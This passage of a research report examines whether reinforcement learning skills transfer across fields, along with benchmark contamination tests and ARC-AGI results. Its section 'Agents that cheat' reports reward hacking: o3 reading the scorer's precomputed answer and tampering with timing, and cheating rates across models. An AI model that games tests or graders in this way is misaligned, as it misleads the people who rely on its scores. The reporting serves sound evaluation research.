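The example is an extreme case, because real training stops earlier and new problems only partly resemble the training problems. Suppose training has cut C from 20% to 4% on the training problem, which multiplies its probability by 0.2, and has multiplied the probabilities of A and B by 1.2. In the mathematical model, each strategy's probability on a new problem is multiplied by its factor from the training problem, raised to a power that measures how similar the two problems are for the network. With a similarity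 of 0.5, C's factor is the square root of 0.2, or 0.45, and the factor for A and B is 1.10. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, C falls from 20% to about 9% on the new problem, and B rises from 30% to 34%. With a similarity of zero, nothing changes.

This could explain why Qwen and Gemma responded differently to the same problems. If the two models began with different preferences, or represented different problems as similar, the same rewards would favour different strategies on the other tests. But nobody measured either beforehand, so the theory explains the results after the fact and did not predict which scores would fall.

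Cheng and colleagues tested whether RL narrows a model's choice of strategies. They collected 16 responses from Qwen to each of 240 questions before RL on mathematics and another 16 afterwards, then had another language model sort the responses by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least a given distance apart in a list. Before training, eight responses used binary search (a fast way of searching sorted data), six compared pairs one by one and two used a third method. After training, all 16 used binary search.

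In 12.7% of its responses, the trained model followed a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier responses. Those strategies are not necessarily new, because a strategy that a model uses in 5% of its responses has a 44% chance of being absent from a sample of 16.

The difference between reweighting and learning looks small in much larger samples. Cheng and colleagues collected 1,024 attempts at each of 100 puzzles from BoxNet, which involves moving coloured boxes to their targets. After RL on mathematics, the number of puzzles solved at least once rose from 34 to 51 for Qwen and from 16 to 30 for Gemma. On one puzzle, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded in 749 afterwards. If Gemma already had the right strategy, it used that strategy too rarely for any ordinary test to find it. For someone who wants the puzzle solved, raising the success rate from under 0.3%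 to 73% is as useful as teaching the model a new skill.

### Forgetting

Training on one subject can also make a model worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, forgetting was much more severe after imitation than after RL. When Gemma learned from 40,000 worked mathematics solutions by a larger Qwen model, it did worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Qwen did worse on ten of them, although its mathematics scores were higher after imitation than after RL (63.0 compared with 33.1 on AIME 2024).

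The theory of strategies can also explain this, because RL rewards every strategy that works, while imitation reinforces only the one in the demonstration. Gemma may have declined more than Qwen because the solutions came from another Qwen model, whose usual strategies differed more from Gemma's than from Qwen's.

The models probably still have some of the ability they seem to have lost. After imitation, both scored exactly zero on HaluEval, where each answer is yes or no. Random guessing would get many of the questions right, so they had most likely stopped answering in the form the test accepts. At least one of the ToolUse failures after RL is similar. When asked for facts about axolotls, the original Qwen made one correct database request. The RL version made the same request, but then invented the next part of the exchange and repeated the request, so the grader marked it wrong.

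Models can become unreliable even at their own training tasks. In *ROSS*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a model at the end of RL on 98 very hard mathematics problems that it had solved at least once during RL. It solved 37.7% of them on a typical single attempt but 99% within 32 attempts, so it could still find the solutions. This doesn't prove that the model had got worse, because one earlier success may have been luck. After the researchers trained the model again on selected parts of its earlier successful solutions, its average on three mathematics competitions rose from 75.2% to 77.0%.

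### From office work to software

Training on longer and more varied tasks has produced more consistent gains. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 everyday office tasks in 27 categories, including spreadsheets, calendars, web searches and files. A successful attempt typically takes 30 to 40 steps, and none of the tasks involves software engineering. They then tested the model on 40 other tasks from their own collection and on five outside benchmarks.

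| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 further tasks of the same kind | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks with many software tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service with tools | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4, calling software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, fixing and extending real software | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, work at a command line | 44.9% | 47.7% |

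The 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is the most interesting because the model solved about 42 more of the 731 tasks in a field that the training left out. It also ran a standard test of its own code in 73% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code to a project, down from 416. It became more likely to check its work in the office tasks too. In one, the original model compiled a partial list of 44 books from a library's records, reread its own list and reported that the catalogue was complete. The trained model compared two versions of the records and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors. Checking that a job is finished is useful in almost any kind of work, so this habit could plausibly transfer.

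Mehta and colleagues trained the model only once at this scale, so they can't tell how much the results would vary from run to run. The largest gain on an outside benchmark was on Toolathlon, which is also the most similar to the training, since the training reused some of its software tools. The office tasks included command-line work, so the model had also practiced some of the kind of work that Terminal-Bench 2 tests. All the researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers and benefits if such data improves models broadly.

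The improvement may also have come partly from another model. Before RL, Qwen was trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi's habits of planning and checking presumably come partly from its own training in programming, and Qwen could have picked them up by imitating Kimi's work on spreadsheets. The experiment was not designed to separate the effect of imitation from that of RL. The reward used in RL also gave failed attempts some credit for making tool calls, finishing normally and using a variety of tools, so part of the gain may come from a greater tendency to try. That would explain why the model's score on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from zero to 16.5% in an earlier set of tests, but it doesn't explain the extra testing of code well, because that testing earned no reward.

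### Predicting what a computer will do

Alibaba's Qwen team tried a different kind of transfer in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). During training, the model reads a record of someone using a computer and the next command, then predicts what the computer will return, instead of carrying out tasks itself. RL rewards accurate predictions.

The team first trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict only the output of a command-line terminal. After 100 training steps, its score on this task rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose in three areas left out of the training, by 11.5 points for programming tools, 11.8 for web searches and 5.0 for calls to other software. The team concludes that the model learned general facts about how computers respond to actions. But all four tests involve the same task, predicting the next response, and the gains in the other areas appeared within the first ten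 training steps. That is enough training for the model to learn what a good prediction looks like, but probably too little for it to learn much about the web.

A second experiment tested the model on tasks less like its training. The team trained it only to make predictions, in several areas, and then had it carry out tasks itself. It improved on all seven benchmarks, by 3.4 to 12.8 points on the headline measures. Three of the benchmarks came from areas absent from the training, and the model gained 11.3, 9.7 and 9.0 points on those. It had never used a tool in this training, so it can't simply have practised the format of the tests.

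An example suggests how prediction helps. The model was asked to set up a mailing list but kept getting an error because the mail server did not recognise the list's address. Before training, it wrongly predicted that changing the delivery settings would be enough, and tried variations until time ran out. After training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject the address before reading those settings, and fixed the right file. Across many such tasks, the share of the model's explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

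Even so, prediction may account for less of the improvement. The team started from an internal version of the model that had not finished its usual training. Prediction training raised that version's scores to 64.9 and 49.4 on two of the three benchmarks from new areas. The public version, without prediction training, scores 65.4 and 47.9. On these two benchmarks, prediction training therefore improved the unfinished model roughly as much as finishing its usual training would have. To show that prediction in particular was responsible, the team would have had to give another copy of the unfinished model the same amount of RL on a different task.

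### Why the studies disagree

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the least encouraging results. It compares 18 open-weight models before and after developers trained them with RL. On average, accuracy rose 2.9 points in the fields the training covered and fell 3.2 points in the others. Results varied widely between models. One gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere, while another gained 30 points in programming, the field it was trained in, and lost 23 elsewhere.

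Because those developers had used different methods, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model themselves, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-based fields, with 40,000 problems each. Training on either mathematics or programming improved the other, but did not help with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-based problems helped somewhat with mathematics and programming, but carried over poorly from one knowledge-based field to another. The researchers think gains transfer when two fields require similar patterns of reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps, whereas a legal question may require weighing conflicting passages in a long document.

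Part of the disagreement comes from how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks. Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to prove theorems while consulting a textbook. Its accuracy rose by 31.5 points on new problems from textbooks used in training and by 20.0 points on unfamiliar textbooks. It rose almost as much, by 29.9 points, on probability and statistics, which the training had left out. The gains were only 1.7 and 2.3 points on two benchmarks that tested different tasks, searching a collection of documents and learning from long texts. Much of what the model learned did not depend on having a textbook, since its accuracy without one also rose, from 55.7% to 71.7%.

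| Experiment | Closer to the training | Further from the training |
|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, mathematics RL | Programming, +10.9 | Following instructions, +0.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues, mathematics RL on Gemma | Programming (LiveCodeBench), +0.3 | Graduate-level science, −2.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, 18 models | Fields in the training, +2.9 | Other fields, −3.2 |
| Mehta and colleagues, office tasks | Tool use, +3.5 to +9.6 | Software and command line, +2.8 to +5.8 |
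| Kong and colleagues, textbook proofs | New mathematical subject, +29.9 | Other kinds of task, +1.7 and +2.3 |

The starting model matters at least as much. Huan and colleagues started with a model that had only been pretrained. Such a model often rambles or answers in the wrong form, so any training that rewards careful, complete answers is likely to help it in many fields. Hu and colleagues chose mostly models that could already follow basic instructions, and the small model they trained themselves had already learned to reason from a much larger one. Gemma had also received such training, and it gained little. The newer Qwen model in Zhang and colleagues' work also gained little. Mathematics RL raised its average score by 2.4 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming, and lowered its score for following instructions by 0.8. If this is right, the large gains across fields in some studies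 partly reflect a one-time benefit that leading models received long ago.

Starting from pretraining alone can't be the only factor, because the model in Hu and colleagues' comparison that gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere had also started that way. But unlike most of the others, Mehta and colleagues trained on 27 categories of work at once. A strategy that earns rewards in spreadsheets, calendars and web searches is more likely to be useful in a new setting than one that earns rewards only in competition mathematics. Under Cheng and colleagues' theory, varied training should also preserve more strategies, because each is more likely to succeed on at least one kind of task.

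Another of their results supports the same conclusion. When they added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 in mathematics, Qwen's score on AIME 2024 was 46.2, compared with 33.1 after training on mathematics alone. Programming practice seems to have improved its mathematics more than additional mathematics would have. But its scores for following instructions and using tools fell even further below their starting levels, so adding a second subject did not prevent forgetting.

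### What open models leave unsettled

The models in these transfer experiments have between 1.5 and 122 billion parameters and are much weaker than the leading models. Most are Qwen models or derived from them, and Cheng and colleagues' results for Gemma suggest that other families may behave differently.

Developers of open models usually keep their pretraining data as secret as developers of the leading models do. Mehta and colleagues could not rule out that Qwen's pretraining data included the benchmarks. Even without contamination, that data surely included a great deal of software. Training on office tasks may have helped the model use what it had already learned about programming, in which case the improvement would not show how it would perform in a field its pretraining data didn't cover.

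Leading developers also train on RL environments from many fields together, at a far larger scale than a university can afford. If variety promotes transfer, these small experiments underestimate how far skills carry over in the leading models. If additional RL mostly reinforces what it rewards, more of the leading models' range may come from separate training in each field, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world. A developer could test this by repeating its usual RL without one whole field, such as law, and comparing the resulting model with its normal one on legal work. No leading developer has published such a comparison.

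## Tests of whether training already covered the questions

Researchers who can't retrain a leading model can still check the finished one for signs that its training data included a test's questions. They can also compare its scores on that test with its scores on questions that can't have been in the data.

### Four ways a score can overstate ability

A model that scores well on a school arithmetic test, such as the one the question about Oliver's kiwis is based on, can be worse at arithmetic than you would expect from its score.

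| What happened | Example | How researchers look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training included the exact question | The training text contained a web page listing the test's questions and answers | Searching for copies, hiding part of a question, writing fresh questions |
| Training included a reworded version | The training text contained a translation, or the same problem with apples | Comparing texts by meaning, writing fresh questions |
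| The model practised that type of question | The developer trained on a million similar arithmetic problems | Changing the rules of the task, giving every model the same practice |
| The model found the answer or interfered with the grader | An agent opened the file that held the answers | Reading the record of what the agent did |

Training data is contaminated if it includes exact or reworded copies of the test questions. Training can also cover a test without contamination if the model practices on the same type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and stress that it is not malpractice. A developer whose customers want help with spreadsheets has good reason to train on spreadsheets. But differences in the amount of practice make it hard to compare models fairly.

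To make such comparisons fairer, Dominguez-Olmedo and two colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same task-related examples before testing it. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, newer models had seemed to get more out of a given amount of pretraining computation than older ones. After the fine-tuning, old and new models followed the same curve, so the newer models' advantage on MMLU had come largely from training on task-related examples. Most of the apparent emergence the researchers examined also disappeared, including some cases that the choice of scoring method could not explain. The work first appeared in July 2024, before reasoning models, and its findings may not apply to the gains since then.

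### Searching for copies

The most direct check is to compare the test with the training text. A researcher cuts each question into overlapping runs of words and counts how many also occur in the training text. A 20-word question contains 13 runs of eight words. If nine of them match, the overlap is 69%. But changing only the eighth and sixteenth words would break all 13 runs, so this method misses even light rewording.

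Careful developers compare training data with test questions in more than one way. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), the researchers compared the full instructions of 1,535 training tasks with the full text of 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. They looked first for identical stretches of text, then for near-duplicates, and then for tasks that meant the same thing in different words.

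Only someone who has the training data can search it for the test questions. Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked at 30 models in *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* and found that the developers of five had published figures on overlap along with their methods. The developers of four others had released the training data.

Outsiders sometimes search the web instead, assuming that text on the web is probably in the training data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (March 2026), Reddy and Karmakar searched for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. They flagged a question if the top five search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. Among broad subject groups, science, technology and mathematics had the highest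 rate, at 18.1%. The rate for philosophy, a single subject, was 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions.

The search can't establish that any model trained on those pages or benefited from them. Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination added 5.4 points to accuracy in science, technology and mathematics. They multiplied the reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by 0.4, a fixed factor from earlier work, so they assumed the size of the benefit rather than measuring it.

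### Guessing what the researcher has hidden

Another method doesn't require access to the training data. The researcher takes a multiple-choice question, hides one of the wrong options, tells the model which option is correct, and asks it to write the hidden one. Wrong options are fairly arbitrary, so a model that reproduces one word for word has probably seen the question. In a variant, the researcher hides a word of the question instead.

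Reddy and Karmakar ran both tests on the same 513 questions with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B. They call these frontier models, but all date from 2024 or 2025 and are now well behind. Five of the six reproduced the hidden option exactly on 13% to 21% of questions. The models restored the hidden word exactly 47% of the time on average. When matches on at least half the words of the option were also counted, an average of 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorization.

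That last figure is far too high to be a contamination rate. Anyone might guess that the option missing from 2, 4 and 6 is 8, or fill in the missing word in "Which of the ... statements is true?" Reddy and Karmakar compare the models with a program that picks words at random, but language models are trained to predict words from context, so they would do well on this test without having seen any of the questions. The exact matches on wrong options are better evidence. Measuring how much better would require running the same probe on questions written after the models' training ended and counting how many options they still guess.

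DeepSeek-R1 had the oddest results. It never reproduced an option or a word exactly, yet it matched at least half the words of the hidden option 76.6% of the time. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that it had stored the ideas in the questions without the wording, but it seems more likely that the software misread its answers. R1 writes out long reasoning, and if the software compared all of that text with the hidden option, it would find many shared words and no exact matches. R1 also scored only 29% on ordinary MMLU questions in their study, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, whereas its developer had reported about 90%.

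### Fresh questions of equal difficulty

Instead of looking for traces of old questions, researchers can write new ones that are just as hard and compare the scores. Suppose a model answers 95% of 500 old questions correctly and 90% of 500 fresh ones. The gap is 5 points. Its standard error is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 500) = 0.0166, or 1.66 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 1.7 to 8.3 points. It excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 questions in each set, the interval would run from about −2.3 to 12.3 points. That range includes zero, so the same gap would be weak evidence of a real difference.

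The best-known test is GSM1k, from 2024. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, an older and widely used set, in the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people could solve. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word tended to have larger gaps. The leading models of the time showed hardly any gap.

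If the two sets are equally hard, a gap is good evidence that the model's score on the old set depended on those particular questions, usually because it had memorised some of them or close copies. A developer can also produce a small gap by releasing whichever of many versions of a model scores best on the old set, even if none of the questions were in the training data.

But equal scores on the two sets do not show that the model's skill came by transfer, because a model that had practised on a million other school arithmetic problems would also do equally well on both. Chollet's objection to questions that are new to the model but not to its developer applies here. That objection is the reason for tests such as ARC-AGI-3, whose designers try to make the type of task unfamiliar too.

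A gap between scores on familiar and new questions is also not good evidence of memorisation when the two sets differ in difficulty. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) asked eight models to predict how accurately algorithms would recover causes and effects from data. The models gave ranges, which contained the true average 17.7% of the time for nine well-known datasets and 11.7% for four that the researchers had made up. The researchers take this difference as a sign of memorisation. However, success on the made-up datasets depended on their size. It was 20.3% for the smallest, with 12 variables, and 6.2% for the largest, with 60. The models therefore did better on the smallest made-up dataset than on the well-known ones on average, so the difference may have more to do with size than with memory. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate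 of the eight, did better on the made-up data overall. The researchers treat that as evidence of memorisation too, because the pattern varied between algorithms.

### Results on ArxivRollBench

New questions are expensive to write and grade, particularly hard ones. Scientific American describes a test for which a team asked mathematicians in many fields for problems and paid experts to grade the AI systems' answers. The graders met at Harvard for two days to do what one organiser called "kind of a painful, thankless task".

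*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ArxivRollBench, a benchmark that a program generates about every six months from passages in newly posted research papers in eight fields. Each question has four options and asks a model to put shuffled sentences in order, fit missing sentences back into a paragraph, or pick the passage that comes next. The researchers keep the questions secret until they have tested the models, then publish them and generate new ones.

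The 2026 round has 1,121 questions. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Correct, leaving out empty answers | Questions with an answer | Correct, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.8% | 7.9% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.2% | 100% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.4% | 100% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.4% | 99.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.3% | 47.7% | 25.4% |
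| GPT-5.4 | 39.3% | 100% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

The official ranking uses the first column of figures, which puts Kimi K2.6 at the top based on about 89 answers. Liang and colleagues mark Kimi K2.6 and several other models with a warning about empty responses. They count answers in the wrong format as incorrect, which probably explains Gemini 3.1 Pro's zero, since blind guessing would score about 25%. Their original experiments limited models to 50 tokens, and a limit like that would cut off many reasoning models before they reached an answer. Only the models that answered nearly everything in a readable format can be compared.

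Those models show some evidence of real progress on unseen text. The best score rose to 55%, from 44.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the previous round, and memorised answers can't explain the rise. The newer questions don't seem to be easier, since models that took both rounds scored about the same each time (27.5% and 27.7% for a small Llama model, 40.5% and 37.6% for DeepSeek-V3).

The remaining errors may be due as much to the benchmark as to the models. The three leading models that answered nearly all the questions scored only about 28% or 29% on the missing-sentence questions, but more than two thirds on questions about choosing the next passage. Since such different models all scored just above chance on the missing-sentence format, some of those questions probably have no clear answer.

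Liang and colleagues also calculate a score for how much better a model does on public benchmarks than on private ones. For a pair of tests, the score is twice the difference between the public and private results, divided by their sum, so a model with 80% on the public test and 40% on the private one gets 0.67. All 14 models they tested had positive scores, between 0.48 and 1.41. But the public tests were mainly MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and answering exam questions is a different task from putting sentences in order. Because the tests weren't matched for difficulty, a positive score could reflect training on the public questions or just a harder private test. The score has also been calculated only for older models.

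### Rewritten questions

Changing what the solver has to do can sometimes reveal practice on a type of question, which fresh questions of the same type can't. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, first released in 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues altered the rules of 11 familiar tasks. For example, they had GPT-4 add numbers in base nine, where 25 + 36 is 62 rather than 61. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at ordinary addition and much worse in base nine, though still well above chance. A person who understands carrying would be slower in base nine but would still get most answers right.

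*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Scores generally fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further when the problems included irrelevant remarks, such as a note that some of Oliver's kiwis were small. New names and numbers don't change how a problem is solved, so a drop in scores after those changes suggests that the model had learned particular problems. The irrelevant remarks instead test whether a model reads the question or follows the usual steps.

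Reddy and Karmakar's remaining experiment used about 100 MMLU questions. They had GPT-4o rewrite each one twice, once in new words and once with the people and things in it described instead of named. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% with new wording and to 54.5%, a drop of 7.0 points, with indirect descriptions. In their breakdown by subject, the same drop is 11.5 points because the original score is different, a discrepancy they do not explain. Qwen3-235B lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o, which had written both sets, gained 0.6 on the indirect versions and 8.9 on the rewordings. An indirect description makes a question harder for anyone, since the solver first has to work out what it refers to. With so few questions, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

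Newer models have since overtaken all of the models in these results. The best recent evidence on altered questions comes from a benchmark Google released in November 2026.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They started with leading models' failures that had spread on social media, identified the skills involved, and wrote new questions that each tested one skill. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same reasoning.

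Each of the 18 models tested answered every question six times. A model's consistency on one question is the chance that four attempts drawn at random from the six are all correct. That chance is 1 if all six are correct, but only 1/3 if one is wrong, because 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong attempt. Multiplying the figures for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers, four per question, are correct.

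| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 attempts. A large drop is expected, because a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each attempt would be right on all 16 only 61% of the time. The leading models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, either nearly always solved a question or nearly always failed it.

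Individual human raters, working without calculators or other tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the single-attempt score of the leading models. Nobody asked the raters the same question several times or gave them the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. The questions are also harder for models than everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once, and chose the variants in a similar way. Sixteen of the 18 models they scored came out after that selection ended.

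The results mostly count against memorisation. The questions were new and most remain private, so contamination does not plausibly explain the high scores. Among the 12 best models, consistency on originals and variants differed by at most 4.5 points. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar form of a question, as Wu and colleagues had feared, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. These errors occurred in fewer than 1 in 100 of all attempts, although most of the questions contained no such trap. Practice is harder to rule out, because the failures that inspired the benchmark had been circulating publicly and any developer could have trained on similar questions.

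About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, mainly misjudging positions and miscounting objects. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions. Developers' heavy investment in mathematics and coding could explain the difference, but so could a weakness in how the networks process images, which more reasoning would not fix.

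### Errors in the benchmarks

Flawed questions can make a score misleading even without contamination. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 families that had already passed a test on people, because an audit found ambiguous wording, wrong answers or variants that changed the task. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% included statistical tests or uncertainty estimates for comparing models. Many were meant to measure something broad, such as reasoning, without a settled definition of it.

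SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 real software faults. Epoch AI found that nearly half come from one project, Django, and more than 80% come from five. The code is public, so a model may know those projects far better than the ones its users work on. In OSWorld, which tests whether models can operate a computer through its screen, Epoch AI judged that a model could do about 15% of the tasks by typing commands alone, and that about 10% of all the tasks had serious errors.

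Errors in a benchmark's answer key offer a rough check for contamination. If 5% of the listed answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score about 95%. A model that scores 99% has matched most of the wrong answers, which it is very unlikely to do by reasoning.

### Agents that cheat

An agent with access to files and commands can look for the answers during a test, which a model that only writes text can't do. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, told to write a faster program, searched the test software for the correct result that the scorer had already computed, and returned that. Using a new question didn't prevent this, because o3 could find the answer during the test. The model also tampered with the timing, so its program appeared very fast.

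In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for current models across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates on an ordinary benchmark may be higher or lower, depending on how easily an agent can reach the answers or the grader.

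If the rates did carry over, cheating could account for at most about one point of GPT-6.2 Astra's score on an agent benchmark and about four points of Fable 5.2's, but it could account for most of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. An agent that cheated might still have been able to do the task honestly, so counting those runs as failures could underestimate the agent's ability. Closing the loophole and rerunning the test would be fairer.

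## Results on games designed to be unfamiliar

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to test models on unfamiliar types of task as well as new questions. François Chollet published the first in 2019, alongside his argument for measuring how efficiently a system learns skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop, now builds the tests and runs competitions on them.

### The puzzles that came first

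Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that an object holds together when it moves. Wide reading should therefore give a model no advantage, and remembering old puzzles shouldn't help either, because every puzzle has its own rule.

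The puzzles stayed hard for AI systems for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved roughly 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, scores stayed below 20% until 2024. That year competitors reached 53.5% by training a network further on each puzzle's examples, and OpenAI's early reasoning models also made rapid progress.

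ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but used rules with several steps, so people needed about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The best competition entry that year scored 24%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that coverage explains some of this progress. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the grids contained only numbers. The model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC-AGI's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The foundation believes that models have trained on enormous numbers of similar puzzles, perhaps ones that other models generated. The colour code is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC-AGI puzzles but weak evidence that it had trained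 on so many, because anyone can download the public puzzles and the accompanying code.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The screen is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. A model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the rules are or what counts as winning.

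The designers ruled out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared new games with existing ones, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that shows how the game works, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

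Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, which are semi-private, to test commercial models, and the remaining 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and have deliberately different mechanics, so that practice on the public set is of limited help.

ARC Prize paid members of the public to try the games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it. This is what ARC Prize means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Most individuals do much worse. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another.

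### How ARC Prize scores a game

A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs. For level l, let h be the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, and let a be the number of actions the model took. In a game with n levels, of which the model completes the first k,

level score S(l) = min(1.15, h / a)²

game score = the smaller of (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n) and (1·S(1) + 2·S(2) + … + n·S(n)) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

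Levels that the model doesn't complete score zero, and the benchmark score is the average over all games. (The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, apply the cap of 1.15 after squaring instead of before.)

A model that matches the baseline number of actions gets 100% for the level, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions. Later levels carry more weight, so a model that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

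The baseline for a score of 100% leaves out everyone who got stuck, which raises the standard. OpenAI estimates from the records of human games that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of those two models and found three common kinds of failure. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. They mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger, Breakout and other games from their training data, then wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. They also won levels without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second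 level required pushing shapes into place, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the memory features offered by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and replaces older material in long conversations with a shorter version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score and the cost of the run at each level of reasoning effort.

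| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
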